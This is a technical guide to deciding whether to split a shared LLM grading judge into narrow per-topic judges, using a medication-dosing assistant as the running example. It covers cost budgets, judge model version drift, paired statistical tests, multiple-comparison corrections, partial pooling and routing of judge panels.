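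A longer rubric is not necessarily better. Borgohain and Mariathas found no clear link between the number of words in a criterion and how often physicians disagreed about it. Automatically expanded rubrics made the judges much worse on one of the RAND benchmarks. According to Han and Kim, *ResearchRubrics* also found that concrete examples helped, but having a model elaborate the criteria did harm. A sentence is worth adding if it moves verdicts on the building labels closer to the pharmacists' grades.

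### When to change the judge itself

Sometimes the judge keeps passing bad answers even though the rubric specifies exactly what they lack. The team can check whether the judge is using the rubric by reversing one rule, for instance by telling it to fail answers that state a daily maximum. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge is following its own standard. If they change, but the judge still misses a dose of 320 mg when the criterion specifies 240 mg, it can't apply the criterion reliably. The team can try neutral labels or more reasoning, but if neither helps, the team needs a different model or one trained on pharmacists' grades.

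A rubric that leaves out something pharmacists take for granted is harder to spot. One way to check is to have a careful person with no pharmacy training grade the same answers using the rubric. If that person's grades match the pharmacists' and the judge's don't, the rubric contains enough information and the problem is the judge. If the person makes the same errors as the judge, the pharmacists are using knowledge that isn't in the rubric, and the team should ask them for it before replacing anything. If the pharmacists agree on the grades but can't explain why, no rubric can include that knowledge, and training a judge on their grades may be the only way to capture it.

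## What many narrow judges cost to run and maintain

Every extra rubric or trained judge is something the team has to keep in working order. Suppose the assistant now covers twelve topics, and the team is considering a judge for each. It would have to pay for:

- model calls, for every answer that a judge grades
- expert labels, to build the judges and to check them
- rubric writing, by someone who knows the topic
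- a router, with its own labels and tests
- version control, meaning a record of which model, prompt, rubric and router produced each verdict
- renewed checks when the judge's model, the assistant or the users' questions change

Splitting by topic hardly changes the running cost, because each answer still goes to one judge. Splitting by quality dimension adds calls, but in Rao and Callison-Burch's test it less than doubled that cost for two of the three models.

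### A yearly budget

The costs add up as follows:

yearly cost = model calls + rounds of checks × cost per round + judges × (building + upkeep) + router

cost per round = slices × answers per slice × experts × hours per label × hourly rate

Suppose that in each round of checks, two experts each grade 200 answers per topic, at five minutes per answer and $100 an hour. Twelve topics would take 400 hours and cost $40,000. A single pooled sample of 200 answers would take 33 hours and cost about $3,300.

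The team runs two rounds a year and grades a million answers. Each judge takes 40 hours to build and 20 hours a year to maintain, and the router takes 50 hours a year, all at the same hourly rate. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives prices of $0.00156 per call for a strong judge and $0.000195 for a cheap one. This example uses the cheap one as the router.

| First-year cost | Shared judge, pooled check | Shared judge, checked on each topic | Twelve narrow judges |
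|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $1,560 | $1,560 | $1,755 |
| Expert checks | $6,667 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Building | $4,000 | $4,000 | $48,000 |
| Upkeep | $2,000 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Router | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $14,227 | $87,560 | $158,755 |

The narrow judges appear to cost eleven times as much as the shared one, and about half of the difference comes from measuring accuracy on each topic. The pooled sample is cheap because it has only about 17 answers per topic, which gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points on each topic. A team that needs to know how accurate its judging is on dosing has to buy the same labels whether or not it splits the judge. With the same checks, the split costs about $71,000 more in the first year and $27,000 more in later years, when there are no new judges to build.

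The example probably understates the cost of building the shared judge, since 40 hours is not long to write criteria for twelve topics. Model calls could also cost far more. Li's prices are based on about 600 tokens of input, and a long rubric would need more. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives a rough range of $10 to $50 per 1,000 judgements. At the top of that range, judging a million answers would cost $50,000, more than a full round of expert checks.

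Upkeep hours are the least reliable part of the budget, because few measurements have been published. Some companies have described the work of setting judges up, though. DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes a team that labelled 807 answers by hand and debated every edge case. Label Studio, which sells labelling software, describes how 32 experts set the standard for the automated judges of a health assistant for the US National Institutes of Health. A team that wants a reliable figure for maintenance will probably have to log its own hours.

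### When the judge's model changes

The company that provides a model can update or withdraw it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score shifted in all five pairs. It fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and the smallest shift was 19 points. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

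A team can correct a shift like that if the new judge still ranks answers in the same order, but it may not. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of machine-learning research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it useless for ranking them. After the switch, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, though much of that turnover was noise, since rerunning the same version changed about 45% of the selection on average.

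On 48 code-review items, the same swap made the judge more lenient, but it could still tell good items from bad ones. A team therefore can't assume that a new model that works on billing is safe for dosing.

Rewording the prompt may not restore a judge's old standard after a model change. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 papers. Both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

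Choosing a dated model version may not prevent its behavior from changing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June under the same protocol, and attributes the difference to a silent update. This is a single case, though, and all eight June results were exactly zero, which could also come from a fault in the experiment.

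Checking a new judge model is cheap if the team has kept its labelled answers. The experts' grades are still valid, so the team only has to run the new judge on the same answers. At Li's price, rescoring all 2,400 answers costs less than $4.

Zhang and Yang propose a procedure for checking a new version of a judge, which takes about 200 calls on 48 fixed items. The team first checks whether the new judge still separates good items from bad ones, and rejects it if more than half of its scores are identical. The team then checks whether the order of the items has changed more than it would between two runs of the same version. If it has, the team should rescore everything it wants to compare, or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, the team can correct the scores. Zhang and Yang settled the procedure's thresholds after seeing some of their results, but they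 then tried it on a later change, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. That test led to a correction, which reduced disagreement about which proposals cleared the threshold from 33% to 19%.

### When the answers change

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had two models grade shopping chatbots' replies from 1 to 5, while software rewrote the judges' prompts so that their grades would match human grades. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies.

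The study tested twelve combinations of model and rewriting method. In all twelve, the rewritten prompt lost some or all of its advantage over the original. For example, the average error of one GPT-5.4-nano judge rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, which was 12% worse than with the original prompt. After more rewriting, all twelve beat the original, but most had a smaller advantage than at first. Tuning a judge closely to one kind of answer may make it worse on others, which would be a particular risk for narrow judges, but the study did not establish that this caused the losses.

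Rewriting the prompt whenever errors rose worked better than rewriting it on a schedule. In the best case, it reduced the average error over the whole run from 0.53 to 0.47. But the software received a human grade for every reply immediately and for free. Having two experts grade one answer cost the dosing team about $17.

If the pass rate for dosing falls, the team also has to find out whether the assistant got worse or the judge got stricter. Li's solution is to have the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. The answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores means the judge has changed.

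In simulations on two datasets, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed answers, and one regraded for every five new answers, the method detected the switch in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 fixed answers, and one regraded for every twenty new answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Running an ordinary significance test after every new result is a poor substitute, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. On one dataset, this raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

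Li also found that one monitor for all topics never detected a mild drop in quality on a single topic, whereas separate monitors did. The team should therefore track quality on each topic separately, even if it keeps a shared judge.

### When the experts revise their criteria

Experts often change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the outputs of a model that picked out names from tweets. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns. Others added criteria when they came across new kinds of mistake. The researchers called this criteria drift and concluded that people cannot settle all their criteria before seeing any outputs. One participant asked whether maintaining the judges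 would mean repeating the whole process.

Later studies found similar revisions. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), the 15 practitioners studied often revised criteria to make them more specific. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but asked how much of this was a real change of standard and how much a reaction to those particular outputs. A team could test this by trying the revised criterion on a new batch of answers before adopting it.

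A revised criterion can make old labels invalid. If the pharmacists decide that a dosing answer no longer has to state the syrup's strength, they need to regrade the 200 dosing answers, which costs up to $3,300. Labels for the other eleven topics are still valid. But if the team redefines "complete" in a criterion that all topics share, experts may have to regrade all 2,400 answers, which costs up to $40,000. Separate criteria for each topic therefore limit the cost of a revision, even if one judge applies them all.

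### Edits that help one task and harm another

Changing a shared prompt can have similar side effects. Commey added the same general rules to the prompts for different tasks and ran 30 cases of each on two small models. These are the numbers of cases that passed:

| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 4, then 22 | 0, then 2 |
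| Answering from documents, with citations | 26, then 9 | 19, then 22 |

The rules greatly improved Qwen's data extraction but made its cited answers much worse, while Llama did slightly better on both. Commey ran each case only once and scored the cited answers by looking for citation marks and expected words, so Qwen's lower score may partly reflect formatting. The prompts also told the models how to do a task, not how to judge one.

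If judge prompts behave in the same way, an edit that improves grading on billing could make the shared judge worse on dosing. Separate prompts would prevent that, but the team could also catch it by testing each edit on the building labels from every topic, which costs only a few dollars in model calls.

### Ways to spend less

If the twelve narrow judges share one prompt template, the team can fix the output format or the grading instructions once instead of twelve times. It still has to test the new template on all twelve topics.

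The team can also save money by buying labels when something changes, instead of repeating the full round of checks twice a year:

| What changed | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or the shared template | Rescore the labelled answers on every topic |
| The criteria for one topic | Have experts regrade that topic's labelled answers |
| The assistant or its users' questions | Have experts grade new answers on the affected topics |
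| The router or its categories | Check the routing on a new sample of messages |

One full round and new labels for three topics would cost $50,000 a year, compared with $80,000 for two full rounds.

The team still needs a regular test to catch silent updates. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays would catch four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest change would take about 100. A pass-or-fail judge would probably need more examples, because each verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000.

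Correcting the shift also took few labels. Sunkavalli reduced the judges' typical error from 191 to 162 points with 30 human-graded essays, and only to 160 with 100. After either correction, the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays.

Experts can grade more answers on some topics than on others. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), a model grades every answer and experts grade a sample, grading more answers where the model predicts their grades poorly. The dosing team could use this method to shift some of its expert grading from billing to dosing.

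Replacing pharmacists with cheaper graders is riskier. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends 30 labels from an expert over 300 from non-experts. This is sensible for building a judge, but 30 labels are too few to check one, because the margin of error at 80% agreement is about 14 points.

### Screening judges before buying labels

A team can reject some weak judges before any expert grades an answer. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five models score 1,200 answers on seven qualities. The answers came from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Three of the models were open models that a school could run itself, and two were commercial.

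The researchers first looked for missing, invalid or constant scores. They then checked whether each open model's rankings of the answers agreed with those of the two commercial models about as closely as the commercial models agreed with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B met this standard on six of the seven qualities. Granite 4.2 30B met it on only one, so the researchers dropped that model. They found no clear case of a judge favouring its own model family.

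Granite's scores had other warning signs. It gave 98% of answers full marks for safety. Some of the coach's answers had run on into repeated or invented text until they hit the length limit, and Granite scored these as highly for correctness as its other answers.

No dental expert graded the answers, so the study can't show that the two remaining open models are accurate. Even the commercial models' safety ratings correlated only weakly (0.34), which made that standard easy to meet. One of these models, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged invented claims in 39 answers that no other judge flagged. It may have been wrong, or the only judge to catch them. If a dosing team drops the judge that disagrees with the rest, it could lose the only one that catches a missing daily maximum.

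Screening also saves fewer labels than a team might expect, because experts grade answers rather than judges, and the same 200 dosing labels can test two candidate judges or ten. The main saving comes from finding out that a judge passes nearly everything, or often returns no score, before the team pays for a full round of checks. The team still needs experts to write the criteria and to test whichever judge it chooses.

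## How to decide whether a split is worth making

A team that suspects its shared judge is weak on dosing can reach a decision in seven steps:

1. Define the slices in advance, for example dosing, billing and general health, and write down the smallest gain that would justify a separate judge.
2. Measure the shared judge against expert labels in each slice.
3. Where it does badly, try the cheap remedies: a clearer rubric, a correction fitted on that slice's labels, or separate calls for separate criteria.
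4. Build a narrow judge only for a slice where a gap remains.
5. Run the narrow judge and the improved shared judge on the same held-out answers.
6. Repeat the comparison with the router deciding which answers go to the narrow judge.
7. Adopt the narrow judge, reject it or gather more labels, by a rule written down before the comparison.

### How large a gain is worth having

At the rates in the yearly budget above, one dosing judge and its router would cost about $11,000 in the first year. If the assistant answers 100,000 dosing questions a year, a gain of five percentage points corrects about 5,000 verdicts at $2.20 each, while a gain of one point corrects about 1,000 at $11 each. Suppose the team decides that a gain of less than five points doesn't justify the split. It may also want a separate minimum for specificity.

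The cheap remedies come first because they can close the gap for a few dollars in model calls. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) extended the category-sentence experiment to Anthropic's models. The best result overall, 85.8%, came from a small model with the category sentence and eight averaged scores, at 1.3 times the cost of one score from the large model. Three scores gave most of the benefit of eight. A team that built narrow judges before trying this could easily pay more for worse results.

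If the team rewrites the rubric after looking at the shared judge's errors on the 300 labelled dosing answers, the team needs new labelled answers for the final comparison.

### Comparing two judges on the same answers

Suppose pharmacists grade 100 new dosing answers and both judges grade them too.

| | Narrow judge right | Narrow judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared judge right | 64 | 6 |
| Shared judge wrong | 16 | 14 |

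The shared judge is right on 70 answers and the narrow judge on 80, a gain of 10 points. On 78 of the answers the judges are both right or both wrong, so only the other 22 can show which is better. If *b* is the number that only the narrow judge gets right, *c* the number that only the shared judge gets right, and *n* the number of answers, then:

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

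Here the margin is 1.96 × √21 / 100, or 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. If each judge had graded a different set of 100 answers, the margin would have been 12 points, because one set might have been easier than the other. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared pairs of models on 40 sets of benchmark results, and the paired method typically needed less than half as many items as the usual formula for separate samples.

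The exact sign test, also known as the exact McNemar test, calculates how likely a result at least this uneven would be if the judges were equally good. In that case, each of the 22 answers would be equally likely to favor either judge, and the probability of a result at least as uneven as 16 to 6, in either direction, would be 0.052. That is just above the usual limit of 0.05, although the interval just excludes zero. The two methods give different results because the interval relies on an approximation and the exact test is more conservative.

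The exact test may be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated that with up to 100 pairs, its false alarm rate hardly rises above 3%, against an intended 5%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. One of their examples, a trial with 161 cancer patients, has the same 16 to 6 split, and its mid-*p* value is 0.035. Either test is defensible, but a team that switches to mid-*p* after seeing 0.052 is choosing the test for its result.

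The team should also look at which answers the judges disagree on. Suppose the 16 are all good answers that the shared judge wrongly failed, and the 6 are all bad answers that only the shared judge caught. Then the narrow judge agrees with pharmacists more often but also lets through more bad advice.

The same arithmetic shows how many labels to buy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the 0.05 level, a team needs about

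*n* = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the judges' results on a single answer. If the judges differ on 22% of answers, a 10-point gain needs about 165 answers and a 5-point gain needs about 680. A team with a minimum of five points and 200 labels per topic should therefore expect some inconclusive results.

### Adopt, reject or gather more labels

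A workable rule is to adopt the narrow judge if the measured gain is at least five points and statistically significant, and to reject it if the whole confidence interval for the gain is below five points. In any other case, the team collects more labels, or keeps the shared judge if more labels would cost too much. A stricter team could require the whole interval to be above five points, but it would need many more labels.

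With 16 against 6, the gain is large enough but could still be luck, so the team gathers another 100 answers. If the count becomes 32 against 12 on 200 answers, the gain is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to about 4 to 16 and the exact *p* is about 0.004.

If the team had tested three slices, the simplest correction, called Bonferroni, would divide the limit of 0.05 by three. The dosing result would pass, since 0.004 is below 0.017. The team has also checked its data twice, and stopping as soon as a result looks good makes a false positive more likely. If it planned both checks in advance, it can divide the limit by two again, to 0.008, and the result still passes. Testing after every new answer requires a much stricter limit. In Kotawala's analysis of a 12,000-question benchmark, using a limit that stayed valid however often the data were checked roughly doubled the number of items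 needed.

The 10 points also depend on the router sending every dosing answer, and no others, to the dosing judge. The final comparison therefore has to use the router's actual choices and include answers from other topics, weighted by their share of traffic.

### Gains that are only luck

A team that builds a narrow judge for each of twelve topics, tests them all and keeps the ones that win risks mistaking chance for a real difference. If none of the twelve were really better or worse than the shared judge, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

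Bonferroni prevents most of these, but it also rejects some real gains. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose the *p*-values are 0.004 for dosing, 0.020 for billing and 0.30 for general health. Bonferroni accepts only dosing, because 0.020 is above its limit of 0.017 (0.05/3). Holm also accepts billing, because its limit for the second-smallest value is 0.025 (0.05/2). With dozens of slices, a team might prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which allows a few false gains but limits their expected share of the gains accepted.

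The ISIS-2 trial is a famous medical example of how misleading subgroups can be. More than 17,000 heart attack patients received either aspirin or a placebo. *Current misconception 3* recounts that aspirin clearly saved lives overall, with 804 deaths in the aspirin group and 1,016 in the placebo group. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin seemed to do nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini (150 deaths with aspirin, 147 with the placebo) and to halve deaths among Capricorns.

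A significant gain on dosing but not on billing also doesn't show that a narrow judge suits dosing better. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, which sets out checks for medical reviewers, recommends testing the difference between the subgroups. Suppose the gain is 10 points on dosing and 4 on billing, each with a margin of error of 6 points. The difference is 6 points with a margin of about 8.5, so the two gains could easily be the same. The new judge's prompt may then be better overall, and the team should try it on everything.

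#### Slices found by searching the labels

Some teams look for a pattern in the judge's errors and define a slice to match. This is a good way to get ideas, but the same labels cannot confirm them. If a team makes answers about ibuprofen for toddlers a slice because the judge failed on five of the seven, a test on those same seven answers is bound to look bad.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested a method that searches one half of the examples for patterns and checks them on the other half. The method shuffles each property's labels across the examples to measure the differences in error rate that chance alone produces. It reports a pattern only if the difference is large compared with the shuffled ones and is still at least 10 points, in the same direction, on the second half.

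In simulations with 41 candidate patterns and no real ones, the search found at least one false pattern in 23% of runs. Checking the patterns on the second half of the data reduced that to 8.5%. The standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, reduced it to 1.4% with the same check, so a team can use that.

Few real patterns passed the check either. With 115 to 160 examples, the method confirmed a true gap of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. The gap had to exceed 35 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time. So a team that searches 150 labelled answers and confirms nothing has learned very little about whether its judge has weak spots.

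The problem remains when a language model does the searching. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) reports that many such methods for finding patterns in a model's behaviour produce a high share of false patterns.

#### Using the same test labels repeatedly

Once you use test results to revise the judge, the test labels become tuning labels, and scores on tuning data can be misleading. In a small example from Lail and Markham, a blend of scores from a small and a large model reached 83.2% on the data they used to tune it. On held-out questions it reached only 80.2%, below the 81.5% from averaging eight scores from the large model.

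*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents ways to reuse held-out data safely by revealing as little as possible about it. In one, the analyst can ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is above a certain level. A team can do something similar by having a colleague keep the test labels and report only whether a new judge beat the old one by the agreed minimum. A few hundred labels still won't allow unlimited attempts, but they should stay useful for more attempts than if the colleague reported the full score each time.

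#### Small slices and repeated questions

If 200 answers come from 50 questions with four answers each, they can contain much less information than 200 independent answers, because a judge that misunderstands a question may misjudge all four answers to it. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of answers by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of answers per question and ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar the results are within a question. With *m* = 4 and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so 200 answers give about as much information as 125 independent ones.

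Kotawala applied this to nine comparisons between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, treating the 14 subjects as groups. The benchmark was then too small to settle six of the comparisons, up from four. In one of the six, the apparent gap of 6.6 points came mostly from a few subjects.

#### A neglected baseline

People usually put more work into the new judge than the old one. If someone spends a week on the dosing prompt and compares it with a shared prompt that nobody has touched for a year, the result partly measures that week of work. The category sentence alone added 3 points in Lail's experiment, so a dosing judge could show a gain that size just because its prompt mentions doses.

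For a fair comparison, both judges should have the same underlying model, the same reference doses and equally good examples, and the team should make about the same number of attempts at writing each prompt. The number of calls per answer should also match, so if the narrow judge averages three scores, the shared one should too.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the assistant covers twelve topics and the shared judge agrees with experts on 80% of answers overall. It agrees on 70% of 200 dosing answers and 60% of 20 vaccine answers. Twenty answers are too few to conclude that the judge does worse on vaccines than on dosing. Assuming 80% agreement on every topic would be wrong too.

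Partial pooling draws each topic's result towards the overall mean, and draws it further when the result is noisier:

pooled estimate = *w* × topic's own result + (1 − *w*) × overall mean

*w* = *A* / (*A* + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance that chance adds to the topic's result, and *A* is the variance of true accuracy between topics. A team can estimate *A* by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance between topics. Suppose true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 points across topics, so *A* is 25.

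| Topic | Labelled answers | Own result | σ² | *w* | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing | 200 | 70% | 10.5 | 0.70 | 73% |
| Vaccines | 20 | 60% | 120 | 0.17 | 77% |

Dosing is now the weaker of the two topics and the better candidate for extra work. The estimate for vaccines could still be far off, so it makes sense to label more vaccine answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) similarly uses partial pooling to stop collecting data where a model's results are already clear and concentrate on the groups where they aren't.

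In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested a version that pulls each topic's estimate towards a regression model's prediction instead of the overall mean. They estimated four small models' accuracy on individual topics in a range of benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, the pooled estimates had about 30% less squared error than the topics' own averages, and their 95% intervals were about 20% narrower. Most of the improvement was on topics with 15 questions or fewer. In some cases the narrower intervals contained the true value slightly less often than the intended 95%, but most still contained it at least 90% of the time.

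Those benchmarks had at least 40 groups each, which makes it much easier to estimate how much groups really vary. With only three topics, any estimate of *A* would be little more than a guess. Pooling can also hide a real failure, because it pulls every topic's estimate towards the mean, even when the judge really is terrible on that topic. If the judge passed several dangerous answers among the 20 on vaccines, the team should investigate them whatever the pooled estimate is.

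### Stopping and routing

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* is the most direct study of when to add another judge. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a set of labelled items and a pool of candidate judges to work out which judges to call on which items. They measure a judge by its conditional gain, which is how much it adds to the judges already in use.

Suppose the shared judge passes 100 answers, of which experts consider 70 good. If we know only that the judge passed an answer, the best prediction is a 0.7 chance that it is good, and the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Suppose a second judge passes 50 of these answers and fails the other 50. If 45 of the answers it passes and 25 of those it fails are good, the predictions become 0.9 and 0.5, and the average squared error falls to 0.17, a conditional gain of 0.04. A second judge that passed all 100 would have a conditional gain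 of zero on these answers, however accurate it was on its own.

Each candidate judge has one or more of three roles, depending on its gain over the judges already in use. A copy adds almost nothing on any slice of the items, so it is left out of the plan. A complement adds enough across all items to be worth calling every time. A specialist adds enough on one slice to be worth calling on that slice. A complement can become a copy once a similar judge is added.

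Zhu and colleagues add a judge only if

gain − λ × cost > τ

where τ is the smallest gain worth having and λ sets how heavily cost counts. In the main experiments τ was 0.005 and cost did not count. In a version where λ was 0.002 and the most expensive judge had a cost of 5, that judge needed a gain above 0.015.

The search starts with no judges. It adds the candidate with the largest gain, remeasures the gains of the rest, and stops when none clears the threshold. The same search then runs within each slice, starting with the judges already chosen. Three separate parts of the labels are used to fit the predictions, estimate the gains, and test the finished plan.

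These are the average accuracies over ten random divisions of the labels:

| Benchmark | Best single judge | All seven judges | Chosen plan | Calls per item in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.46 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.29 |
| RewardBench (mixed preferences) | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.80 |
| Arena100K (users' preferences) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.00 |

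The search stopped after one judge on both Arena100K and SummEval, a set of graded summaries. On SummEval, calling all seven judges raised the average squared error from 0.045 to 0.060. Extra judges can make predictions worse because there are too few labels to learn what each combination of verdicts means.

LLMBar has the largest improvement, but the specialists may not have caused it. When Zhu and colleagues raised τ to 0.020, the plan averaged exactly 2.00 calls per item, and accuracy rose slightly, to 74.4%. Calling two judges on every item and no specialists would give the same average. At the lower threshold, the plan called DeepSeek V4 Flash and Prometheus on every item in all ten divisions, so most of the gain over a single judge probably came from combining those two.

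The comparison on JailbreakBench is cleaner because the study also reports a plan without specialists. Adding specialists raised accuracy from 82.6% to 85.3% and lowered the average squared error from 0.120 to 0.109. But the 95% intervals for the error overlap, and across the ten divisions, the search chose specialists four times for one slice and twice for the other.

The specialists on LLMBar were also unstable. Even the most common pairings of judge and slice appeared in only five or six of the ten divisions. Building the plan from half the labels hardly changed accuracy, but on average the new plan shared only about a quarter of its calls with the original. Zhu and colleagues suggest deploying only the calls that appear in at least half of the divisions. A dosing team can run the same check by dividing the labels it uses for building in several ways and seeing whether it would choose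 the narrow judge each time.

Six of the seven judges in most of these experiments were small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so stronger judges may have less to gain from each other. The slices also came with the benchmarks. LLMBar, for example, labels each item as an ordinary request or one of several kinds of trick, but the operators of a live service would have to classify items themselves. A plan built mostly on ordinary items also did badly when most of the new items were tricks.

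The specialists also differed from a dosing judge in that they were mostly different models with similar general instructions, and the plan called them in addition to its regular judges. The study therefore doesn't test whether a pharmacist's checklist helps. The dosing team could still borrow the study's arrangement by keeping the shared judge on every answer and adding the dosing judge on dosing answers. The team would pay for two calls on each dosing answer and need labels to decide how to combine the verdicts, but a wrongly routed answer would still have the shared judge's verdict.

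### Extra judges use up labels

The companion study, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026), examines how many labels it takes to combine judges. Seven judges that can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" have 2,187 possible combinations of verdicts. A table with a separate prediction for each combination can capture any pattern, but with only 300 labels, most of its cells will be empty. A weighted average requires estimating only about one number per judge.

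Simple methods such as weighted averages had lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons on four benchmarks with different numbers of labels, and in 11 of them the difference was clearly more than chance. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. Its squared error on that data fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew from 16 to over 500.

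The *Stopping and Routing* plans use tables of this kind, so simpler ways of combining the verdicts might have improved them.

For a moderate number of labels, Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of them to choose candidate judges, half to fit the method of combining them, and a quarter to pick the winner. With 200 dosing labels, that leaves only 50 for picking the winner, too few to tell apart two judges that differ by 10 points. The team would do better to start with one strong judge and compare it with one or two alternatives than to try a dozen.

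They also found that four small judges changed 32.9% of their verdicts when the prompt asked for a single letter instead of a structured reply, though the final error hardly changed. So if a dosing judge and the shared judge disagree on a third of answers, the dosing checklist may not be the reason. The team can find out how much of the disagreement comes from the reply format by giving both judges the same format.

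### When to merge judges again

A useful split can stop being worth maintaining. The team may move the shared judge to a better model, the pharmacists may simplify their criteria, or dosing questions may become a small share of traffic. Whenever the team changes the model behind either judge, it can compare the two judges on the labelled dosing answers for a few dollars.

A *p*-value above 0.05 is not enough reason to merge, since a small sample can give that result even when the narrow judge is much better. The team should check whether the confidence interval for the gain reaches the five-point minimum. Suppose that on 200 dosing answers, only the narrow judge is right on 9 and only the shared judge is right on 7. The gain is 1 point, with an interval from about −3 to just under 5, so the team can merge. If the counts were 5 and 4 on 100 answers, the gain would still be 1 point, but the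 interval would reach about 7 points and the team would need more labels first.

The test should also compare the judges on bad answers alone, because a narrow judge that correctly rejects more of them (higher specificity) may be worth keeping even if overall agreement is the same.

A team can also merge two narrow judges. If it has one judge for doses and another for side effects, it can run each on the other's labelled answers. If the dosing judge grades side-effect answers as well as the side-effect judge does, the team can drop the side-effect judge. If each does worse on the other's answers, the team can try a single judge with both checklists before giving up on a merger.

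Judges that nearly always give the same verdict are easy candidates for merging. In *Stopping and Routing*, Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the pool. Their plan ignored the copies. A method that called every judge and weighted each by its estimated reliability counted the same opinion five times, and its squared error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Near-copies need more care. When the pool contained two differently formatted prompts for each of five models, calling all ten judges was worse than using the best one, but some of the variants still helped on particular slices of the data.

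A merged judge can keep the narrow judge's criteria. The pharmacists' criteria, for example, can become a checklist that the shared judge's prompt includes only for dosing questions. The team then tests the new prompt on every topic and keeps reporting dosing results separately, so that it will notice if the gap returns.
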